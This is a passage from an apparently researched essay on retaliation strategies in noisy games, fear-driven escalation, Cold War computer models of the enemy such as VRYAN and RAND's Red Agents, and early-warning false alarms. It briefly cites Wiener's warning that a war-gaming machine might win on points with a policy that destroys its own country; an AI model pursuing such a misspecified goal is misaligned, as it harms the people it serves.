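One remedy is generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation but lets some defections go unpunished. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version that forgives one defection in three. At these payoffs, a player can't safely forgive more often. An opponent who defects once on purpose gains 2, by getting 5 instead of 3. It then faces a 2/3 chance of retaliation in the next round, which would lower its payoff by 3, so its expected loss is also 2. If the player forgave half of all defections, the expected loss would be only 1.5, and the opponent would gain by defecting deliberately. Forgiving one in three still ends feuds quickly, after two retaliations on average.

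In contrite tit for tat, a player who defects by accident then cooperates and accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. After that, both players cooperate again. Across the accidental defection and the punishment, each player gets 5 points in one round and 0 in the other, so each ends up with one point less than under steady cooperation.

Contrition only works if the player knows that it made a mistake. Herrera and Kydd distinguish errors in carrying out an act, which both sides recognise afterwards, from cases in which the two sides perceive the same act differently. A mistaken launch is usually an error of the first kind, and Boria can apologise for it. After a false alarm, Arden believes that Boria has attacked, but Boria knows that it hasn't, so it will see Arden's retaliation as the first blow. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that two contrite players then punish each other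 just as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. Generosity can end such a feud because it doesn't depend on who started it. But Boyd and Mathew (2021) note that nobody has shown that generous tit for tat sustains cooperation when misperceptions are frequent.

Wu and Axelrod tested both remedies against the 63 programs from the second tournament, in a study Axelrod later reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*. They reversed 1 per cent of all moves at random. A generous version of tit for tat that forgave 10 per cent of defections scored higher than any of the 63, and a contrite version beat all but five. They then ran a simulation in which successful programs became more common from one generation to the next. After 2,000 generations, contrite tit for tat made up 97 per cent of the population. They argue that contrition corrects only a player's own errors, which is enough once the other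 players correct theirs. Generosity works better among players who have made no provision for error, and an automated system that meets an unfamiliar opponent in a crisis is closer to that situation.

Knight and colleagues' rerun gives some reason for caution about generosity. When they added 1 per cent noise, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than average. However, the rerun used only the original 63 programs, which were not designed for noise, so it did not test either of Wu and Axelrod's remedies.

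### Fear of being struck first

Retaliation needs a first act, even an accidental one, but fear might lead two states to fight before either has done anything. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether, between two rational players who understood their predicament, a small initial probability of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each came to fear the other's fear.

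A simple model illustrates how fear could lead to a first strike. Suppose Arden and Boria each value peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100. Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, they have no reason to attack an opponent they trust. But if Arden believes that Boria will strike with probability *p*, the average value of waiting is −100*p*, so striking first is the better choice once *p* passes 40 per cent.

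If each side puts the chance of attack at 2 per cent and both know all these figures, neither strikes. In practice, Boria doesn't know how frightened Arden's leaders must be before they strike, so the more frightened it believes they are, the more likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose each percentage point of fear on one side adds half a point on the other. The original 2 points then add 1, which adds another half, and so on to a total of 4. An initial fear *a* grows to *a*/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the share that passes from one side to the other. When *k* is 0.9, 2 per cent grows to 20 per cent. When *k* is 0.96, it grows to 50 per cent, and both sides would rather strike than wait.

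The initial 2 per cent could be the chance each side assigns to an accidental or unauthorised launch by the other. In Chicken, allowing for Borian errors made Arden's program more careful, but here doing so can make Arden more willing to strike and Boria more afraid that it will.

In the model, making Boria's missiles harder to destroy could also limit the fear. If enough of them would survive to retaliate, Arden might lose 95 instead of 40 by striking first, and it would wait unless it was more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. Arden is therefore safer if Boria's submarines are hard to find. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, makes the related point that a country can improve its own military position by cooperating with potential enemies against surprise attack.

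### How precautions become warning signals

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, described a slower process in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, two states that mainly want security each take precautions that frighten the other. Each knows its own precautions are defensive and assumes its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in response, the build-up looks unprovoked. Assuming that the rival is rational makes this mistake easier. If Arden believes that Boria sees the situation correctly and acts in its own interest, Arden will struggle to explain a Borian build-up except as preparation for an attack.

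The opening of the First World War is a standard example. Herrera and Kydd write that the order of events is not in serious dispute, but their meaning is. The Allies believed Germany started the war by invading Belgium, while Germany saw Russia's mobilisation as the decisive act, one that forced it to mobilise quickly and strike first. If each side is convinced the other began the conflict, neither will think it has anything to apologise for.

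Alerts can produce the same spiral within hours. Suppose a faulty radar leads Arden to send its bombers to scattered airfields. Boria's warning software treats departing bombers as a sign of attack, so Boria starts fuelling its missiles. Arden's software detects this and reports it as independent confirmation of the radar signal, although Arden's own precaution caused the fuelling.

The error can be large. Suppose Arden put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent before the fuelling, that an attacker would certainly fuel its missiles, and that a peaceful Boria fuels them on 1 per cent of ordinary days. By Bayes' rule, the fuelling then raises the chance of attack to about 50 per cent. But a peaceful Boria that has just watched Arden's bombers scatter might fuel its missiles 80 per cent of the time. With that figure, the chance of attack is about 1.2 per cent. A warning program that receives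 no data about its own side's alerts cannot make this correction.

Activity unrelated to a crisis can also escalate it. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* mentions an American test of an intercontinental missile at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Soviet commanders who were already watching for an attack could have mistaken the test for one.

### What machine speed changes

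Suppose Arden's defence minister needs ten minutes to reach her Borian counterpart and ask whether the first act was a mistake. If the patrol ships make one move an hour, she can usually call before anyone retaliates. If automated systems make a move every ten seconds, 60 moves will pass before she gets an answer. By then Boria may have losses of its own to avenge, and a sincere apology for the first act may no longer be enough to stop the retaliation.

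The damage from those 60 moves depends on the rule for retaliation. If each response is 10 per cent stronger than the one before, the last would be about 300 times as strong as the first act, assuming that the weapons lasted. If each is 10 per cent weaker, the exchange fades to almost nothing. Axelrod suggested such weaker responses as a remedy in the 1980s. Speed therefore increases the harm a bad rule does, and the stock-market crash of May 2010 is a civilian example involving trading programs. With a good rule, two fast programs could end an accidental exchange before either minister had heard of it.

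A program can also try to infer whether an act was accidental. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* describes a program that plays the noisy prisoner's dilemma and builds a model of its opponent. When a move doesn't fit the model, the program can wait a few rounds to see whether the odd behaviour continues. Its best version placed third in a competition. Waiting risks only a few points per round in this game, but in a military exchange it may mean losing a ship each round.

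Johnson argues that higher speeds and shorter decision times could make it harder for commanders to shape such cycles of action and reaction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an indirect danger, in which a government that fears losing a fast conventional war before it has time to think may adopt launch on warning or authorize lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The article also gives reasons to expect restraint, since leaders usually want to keep control of escalation and armed forces want weapons that work. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models would escalate in such exchanges.

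### How far the analogy holds

In a repeated game, the threat of punishment in the next round restrains only a player who expects a next round. Someone who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the following round. If the chance of another round is *w*, the expected loss is 3*w*, so defecting brings no net gain only if *w* is at least two-thirds. A nuclear strike that could destroy the other government may leave no next round, so deterrence has to rest on immediate retaliation.

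The steps before a strike do repeat, as ships shadow each other, aircraft test air defences and forces go on alert many times without a war. The theory of feuds applies better to these steps. But if leaders begin to think that the next move could be the last, *w* falls, and they have less reason for restraint when they most need it.

Real rivals can also talk, vary the size of a response and bring in other governments, none of which the basic game allows. Even within game theory, Rapoport, Seale and Colman's *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* questions whether Axelrod's tournaments justify tit for tat as a general-purpose strategy. The model is therefore better evidence that strict retaliation is fragile than that any particular strategy should replace it.

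### The case against forgiveness

A deterrence theorist would object that forgiveness, like backing down in Chicken, rewards an opponent who stages "accidents". For example, tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an opponent can defect every second round without punishment. That opponent averages 4 points a round, while the forgiving player averages 1.5.

Axelrod saw something similar in 1988, when he invited an American and a Soviet specialist to play in front of a conference audience. Each choice had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. Catherine Kelleher, a former White House official, defected six times in nine moves and won by 25 points to 15. Her opponent, Sergei Blagovolin, attributed most of these defections to error, but she had defected deliberately, expecting him to do so. This was only one game between two people. Axelrod calculated that Kelleher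 would have scored 27 and Blagovolin 22 if both had played tit for tat and accepted punishment for their own accidents.

Jervis thought the right policy depends on the opponent. Firmness can stop an aggressor, but it frightens a state that only wants security, and a government in a crisis may not know which it faces. Generous tit for tat is a partial answer, because it forgives often enough to end feuds but not so often that cheating becomes worthwhile. However, the safe amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs, and no amount would be safe if a surprise attack could disarm the victim. Even a reward of 5.5 instead of 5 for a successful defection would lower the limit from forgiving one defection in three to one in six.

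For nuclear weapons, the better reply to the deterrence theorist is that Arden can delay retaliation without forgiving the attack, as it could after a small attack. An attacker gains little from the delay if it expects Arden's surviving forces to strike back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states less confident that they could retaliate after an attack are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If that is right, the states with the least time to check a warning would also be the most tempted to automate their response to it.

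## Cold War computer models of the enemy

Governments put models of their enemies into computers decades before anyone trained a war-gaming program by self-play. A draughts program had already learned to beat its author when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in 1960, and he expected armed forces to want a similar machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since the machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, it would have to learn from war games, which need a rule for deciding who has won. Wiener warned that if this rule differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points with a policy that destroyed the country.

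Wiener worried about the goal a machine pursues for its own side. A designer who models an enemy must also specify the enemy's goal, and can get it wrong in the same way by assuming that the enemy would start a war whenever it could finish with the higher score. A Soviet model of the 1970s and 1980s came close to making this assumption.

### VRYAN's score for the danger of attack

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Soviet Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The KGB named the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main public source on it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The American government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The board had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than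 75 American and British officials.

According to the board, VRYAN went into service in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, economic and political factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The program used all this to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of the combined power of the United States, which was fixed at 100.

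| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | VRYAN's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack by surprise if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. This premise treats the United States as a rational opponent whose goal is to win a nuclear war. Such an opponent, if it never errs, will attack once it can win with few losses, so a measure of American strength can be used as a measure of American intent.

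Evidence against the premise already existed. The United States did not attack in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and its advantage was far greater. Nor did it attack in 1984, when the Soviet score was 15 points below the supposedly safe level. The score had not yet fallen to 40, which a defender of VRYAN could cite, but nobody outside the KGB knows why the analysts chose that number.

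The premise also failed to distinguish winning a war from deterring one. American intelligence later ran simulations that approximated VRYAN, and the board concluded from them that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 nuclear warheads they needed for their military objectives. That is still about 1,500 warheads. In the earlier example of deterrence, a 9 per cent chance of terrible retaliation was enough to stop a calculating attacker. Even if the Soviet Union was sure to come out behind in a war, it could still have deterred one.

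Because the score was a ratio, it could also fall without any hostile act. If combined American power grew by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 45 would drop to 40. An American economic boom or a bad Soviet harvest could contribute to such a drop, depending on the weights, which remain secret.

The board thought such a model might still have appealed to Soviet leaders, since nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But it could not tell how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. Its report contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. Censors removed the words just before this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it or how reliable that source was. The board found no evidence that the Politburo drew up contingency plans based on VRYAN's results, and military operational plans apparently did not depend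 on those results either.

If the claim is true, the rule would have been a mechanical version of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The Soviet Union would have struck because it was weak, on the theory that a rational United States was about to exploit its advantage by attacking. Even if the United States had no such intention, its restraint could not have removed the danger unless the 40,000 elements included that restraint.

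### How Operation RYAN could confirm its own premise

From 1981 the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, also looked for direct signs that an attack was coming. Historians usually call this search Operation RYAN, though the board uses the name VRYAN for both the search and the computer model. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its KGB stations in London and other NATO capitals to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Moscow estimated that an attack would come only seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision to launch it.

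*The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes the signs the KGB wanted its officers to look for. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to evacuate their collections. The final list, which the Warsaw Pact services did not complete until 1986, had 292 items.

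Many of these things also happen in peacetime. If each of the 292 signs appeared by chance in one fortnight out of 50, about six would still appear every fortnight when the West was planning no attack. If blood drives are equally common before an attack and in peacetime, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one does not make an attack more likely. But an officer whose orders list blood drives as a sign of war has a reason to report one and no reason to check how many there were in previous years.

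For example, the board describes a KGB officer in London who reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item in his orders. In March 1984 Moscow praised the station's work and singled out this report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as an urgent cable marked strategically important. Moscow usually received such reports without their sources or context, so it could mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The leaders' anxiety thus led to more reports, which made them more anxious.

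Most of the officers did not believe that an attack was coming. Two of them told their chief in London that Moscow was mistaken, and the station often missed its fortnightly deadline. Regular reports of nothing unusual could have shown Moscow what a normal fortnight looked like, but the officers had learned that headquarters preferred alarming news. Much of this account comes from one KGB officer in London, Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for the British. His account is good evidence about the London station, but other stations may have behaved differently.

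### The dispute over Able Archer 83

One of Moscow's instructions of February 1983 described NATO consultations on using nuclear weapons as a probable stage in preparing a surprise attack. From 7 to 11 November, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in its annual exercise, Able Archer 83. This time it also tested new release procedures and simulated a rise through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

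The board found the Soviet reaction unprecedented. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, significantly more than in previous years. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried" and that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger. But it added that it was hard to tell how worried they were, and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

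Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, had learned during the exercise that Soviet air forces were on higher alert. He recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness in response. His decision avoided an American alert, which would have been the next step in a spiral like the one between Arden's bombers and Boria's missiles. The board regarded this as good luck, since nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack.

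When the report came out, the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that had fought for its release for 12 years, wrote that it showed the war scare had been real. Miles disagrees, mainly on the basis of archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries. He argues that the story of a near-war rests largely on Gordievsky, who told it in several versions, and that none of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out links RYAN to the exercise. Miles found no sign in the archives he searched that Soviet-bloc leaders considered the exercise a cover for an attack or thought of striking first. Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention Able Archer either, although they discuss the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as a moment of great danger.

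Miles also argues that RYAN was still too undeveloped to alarm anyone. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German allies that the main decisions about the project were still to come. RYAN belonged to a KGB research institute, whose staff were still working out how a computer could combine so much intelligence. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for nuclear attacks, and he saw no reason to trust a Soviet system more.

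This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979 and producing monthly reports for the Politburo. Perhaps the index of national power worked early on, while the system for combining 292 warning signs remained a research project. The Advisory Board's sources may also have described an experiment as a finished system. Either way, Miles gives good reasons to doubt that RYAN brought the world close to war in November 1983. He is less able to explain the military precautions, some of which American intelligence detected at the time. Commanders can prepare for an attack that their political leaders do not expect. The KGB's archives, which might show what those leaders thought, remain closed to most scholars.

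### A rational enemy in American estimates

American analysts also assumed a rational enemy, which led them to the opposite mistake. In 1984 two national intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war and that talk of one was propaganda. The board noted that analysts often attributed Soviet policy to prudent calculation rather than fear or anger. They knew that the United States was not going to attack, and they expected a rational Politburo to know it too. Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, similarly found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an attack that was obviously absurd to him. In game theory terms, the analysts assumed that the opponent both chose well and had correct beliefs.

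As a remedy, the board wanted analysts to write out each major interpretation of the evidence and give it two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose an analyst in 1984 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was real. If wrongly dismissing a real fear would do 100 units of harm, and toning down an exercise to calm an imaginary one would do 5, then the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from dismissing the fear and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from taking it seriously, so the analyst should take it seriously even while believing that it is probably false.

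The same difficulty arose in Chicken, where Boria gained by seeming reckless. A government that wanted to stop the deployment of American missiles in Europe could gain by seeming terrified, and American analysts suspected this motive, among others. An analyst who uses the two weights has to state how harmful a mistake in either direction would be, but the weights do not remove this problem.

### RAND's alternative leaders

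RAND, a research institute that works largely for the American government, built several interpretations of the enemy into software. Its Strategy Assessment System was an automated war game in which programs replaced the people who would normally play the leaders. A Red Agent played the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent played the United States. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares the strengths of rival powers, sponsored the work.

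*Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes each agent as a hierarchy, with a model of the national leadership above models of regional commanders. The models consisted largely of rules that a person could read and a computer could run. An invented example is: "If the enemy has crossed the border and our forces cannot hold for three days, ask the national leadership for permission to use nuclear weapons." Such a rule was easy to find and change, unlike an assumption hidden in a threshold.

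National leaders were the most difficult part to model. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, described a method with two main steps. The builders first described an "image" of a leadership in words, including how it saw the world and what risks it would accept. They then turned this loose description into a precise program that could explain its decisions. They did this for more than one image of each side, naming the American versions Sams and the Soviet versions Ivans. One Ivan was more willing to take risks than another. Before choosing a move, a simulated leader could also run a smaller war game inside the main one, using its own, possibly wrong, picture of the other side.

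To build a single rational Ivan, the builders would have needed to know what Soviet leaders wanted and believed, which nobody in the West did. A single Ivan would also have hidden how much the result depended on their guess. Suppose Arden plans to fire a warning shot at a Borian convoy. A cautious Boria would turn back, but a reckless one would sink an Ardenian ship. An analyst who tests the plan only against the cautious version will approve it. Testing it against both shows that the plan depends on something Arden doesn't know about Boria, and the analyst can then look for a plan that is tolerable in either case. Automation made this practical because a computer could repeat the same war many times with one assumption changed, while a game with human players might take days and never run the same way twice.

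Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, adds that most combat simulations kept the enemy's strategy in script-like databases, where nobody could examine it. His examples showed that strategy was critical to the outcome. He also found that having to write explicit rules could change fundamental ideas about how a war escalates or winds down. Another part of RAND's design represented failures of command and control, which most models of the time left out. With a war game that includes them, analysts can at least ask how each leader would react to a launch that nobody had ordered.

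However, American researchers built all the Ivans and could not test them against the real Politburo. Having two versions of the enemy is better than having one only if at least one resembles the real one, and both were likely to share any blind spots the researchers had. The programs were tools for studying wars in advance, so a mistake in an Ivan could mislead a planner but could not set off an alarm during a crisis.

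### Perimeter, which does not model the enemy

Soviet planners also feared that a surprise strike would kill the few people who could order retaliation. The board believed that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that without them the Soviet arsenal would probably go unused. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles, which the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles' true range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

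Perimeter was a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation if the leadership no longer could. The fullest public account is *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system. By this account, the leadership first had to switch Perimeter on, most likely during a crisis. The system then had to lose contact with the leaders and the General Staff, and its sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If all three conditions were met, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no crew, but the leadership reportedly rejected it.

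Perimeter follows a conditional rule that does not depend on who attacked or why, so it avoids VRYAN's error of inferring an attack from the balance of power. It may also have reduced one risk of accident. Yarynich argued that leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on warning and could wait to see whether an alarm was false. Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, by contrast, examined automation as a way to make threats more frightening, which Perimeter could hardly do while it was secret.

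The rule's safety depends on its conditions being independent. If a false loss of contact and a false report of an explosion were independent, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a given day of crisis, both would occur on one such day in a million. But one event could cause both. An accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near Moscow could destroy communications and set off the sensors at the same time. The leaders would already have decided to switch the system on, so the only remaining safeguard would be the crew. They could consider whether a war had really begun, which is not one of the rule's conditions.

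Accounts differ on how much freedom the crew had to refuse. Some suggest that the officers would have used their judgement, while others say they had orders to follow once the conditions were met. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot tell how the system has changed since the 1980s. Some American writers have nevertheless called for the United States to have a similar system.

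### What the archives can show

Surviving records show more about what a system assumed than about how far leaders relied on it. Intelligence reports describe VRYAN's premise and thresholds, the orders for Operation RYAN survive because Gordievsky smuggled out copies, and RAND published its methods. But a leader who reads a score of 45 and does not act on it usually leaves no record of what he thought of it.

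A leader's recorded words may not show what he believed. According to the board, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers in May 1981 that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. In July, according to a record Miles found in the Stasi archives, he told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The first statement fits VRYAN's premise, but the second contradicts it. Andropov may have exaggerated the danger to make his officers work harder, played it down to reassure an ally, or changed his mind.

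## False alarms in nuclear early warning

A model of the enemy matters most when someone has only minutes to interpret a warning. Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet equipment several times indicated a nuclear attack when nobody had launched a missile, and in 1995 a Russian radar detected a real rocket that carried only scientific instruments. Officers rejected all of these warnings, sometimes because other sensors showed nothing and sometimes because a sensible enemy would not have attacked in the way the screen showed.

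### The Moon over Thule, 1960

The United States built its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to detect Soviet missiles flying over the Arctic, and planners expected at least 15 minutes' notice before the first impact. The first radar station, at Thule in Greenland, went into service on 1 October 1960. The Air Force historian Ray recounts in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* that four days later the rising Moon set off an alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The alarm was level five, the highest at the time.

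A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, so a computer can mistake the Moon's echo for that of a recent pulse reflected by something much nearer. The radars at Thule sent two flat fans of pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. The Moon crossed the lower fan and then the upper one 20 minutes later, whereas a missile would have made the same climb within a few minutes.

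NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. Later retellings are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the reported certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of incoming missiles. Neither figure appears in Ray's history. Retellings also often say that a Soviet attack seemed absurd because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. He was there, but Ray does not mention anyone at NORAD relying on that fact.

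The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but its requirements did not mention the Moon. To save money, the Air Force had also opened Thule without a tracking radar that would have helped reject false alarms. Engineers soon kept the Moon's echoes out of the computer. Electrical noise from vehicles and test equipment then caused new false alarms, and after the engineers fixed that, satellites and their debris caused more. Each repair removed a cause that had already produced an alarm, but nobody could list what would cause the next ones.

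### How American officers graded a warning

By 1979 the United States also had infrared satellites, which would detect a launch before the radars could track the missiles. Duty officers watched the data from four command posts: NORAD's, Strategic Air Command's (SAC ran the bombers and long-range missiles), the Pentagon's, and the Pentagon's alternate in Maryland. When something looked suspicious, the officers held one of three grades of conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the warning system, gives the official counts.

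| Grade of conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | 3,703 routine, plus 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Most of the 3,703 routine conferences gave little cause for alarm. Sensors had detected a real source of heat or other physical event, or technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor and expected odd readings. Another 147 conferences dealt with detections of possible threats to North America. Of these, 78 took place in 1979, about one every five days, and 69 in the first half of 1980.

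The counts leave out random faults in computers and communications equipment, which caused some of the most serious alarms. NORAD's spokesmen thought these faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

A threat assessment conference also started the first steps to protect American forces. One took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use his remaining four or five minutes. Another conference, on 15 March 1980, concerned four real Soviet missiles on a training launch. Odom (1980)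 wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one of them could have landed in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, followed computer warnings of a large attack.

### A test attack on live screens, 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning display. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

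NORAD's officers could not tell at first that the warning was false, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed within a minute that it did not match the display. The threat assessment conference ruled the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's verdict, so the two figures may measure different intervals.

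Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Gulf News cites a newspaper report of a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown's memo is the best of these sources because it dates from the same month and draws on internal reports, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

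The former intelligence chief Robert Gates recorded what Brzezinski told him about the alarm in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski with a call to report 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to wake the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, but if it and Brown's timings are both right, officers at SAC had begun to doubt the warning before Brzezinski heard the figure of 2,200.

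The size of the apparent attack gave nobody a reason to doubt the warning, because the people who wrote the test had tried to imitate a real attack. An officer who relied only on his sense of what a rational enemy would do could have found the warning convincing. The political context was of limited help in judging it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes officers' scepticism to low tension between the superpowers, but the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult.

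Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, since the simulation came from software that was testing NORAD's new computers, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of work that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

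The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that American leaders had not heard about the warning at the time. The United States replied that his claims were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought this wording was insulting, and wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that people had become complacent about them.

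### A failed chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Defense Secretary Brown reported the sequence of events to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

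| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and the number soon jumps to 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 long-range missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
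| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

When SAC's officers called NORAD, NORAD had no sign of an attack. Its own display received data by a different route, and it could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts judged the warning false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers did not follow any logical sequence for an attack.

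Only the last of these reasons depends on a model of the enemy. Officers expected an attack to follow a plan, but the twos appeared at random, so they correctly concluded that this was not an attack. The senators worried about this reasoning and asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

Set procedures continued the alert after people had stopped believing it. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming.

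SAC's quick response was deliberate too. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained that in earlier decades some nuclear-armed bombers had always been in the air. By 1980 they waited on the ground, so SAC had to raise their readiness at any sign of missiles, however unlikely, or risk losing them. He stressed that starting engines was reversible and not the beginning of an attack. That is true, but Soviet officers might have taken the alert for the beginning of one, as in the earlier example of Arden's scattered bombers. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

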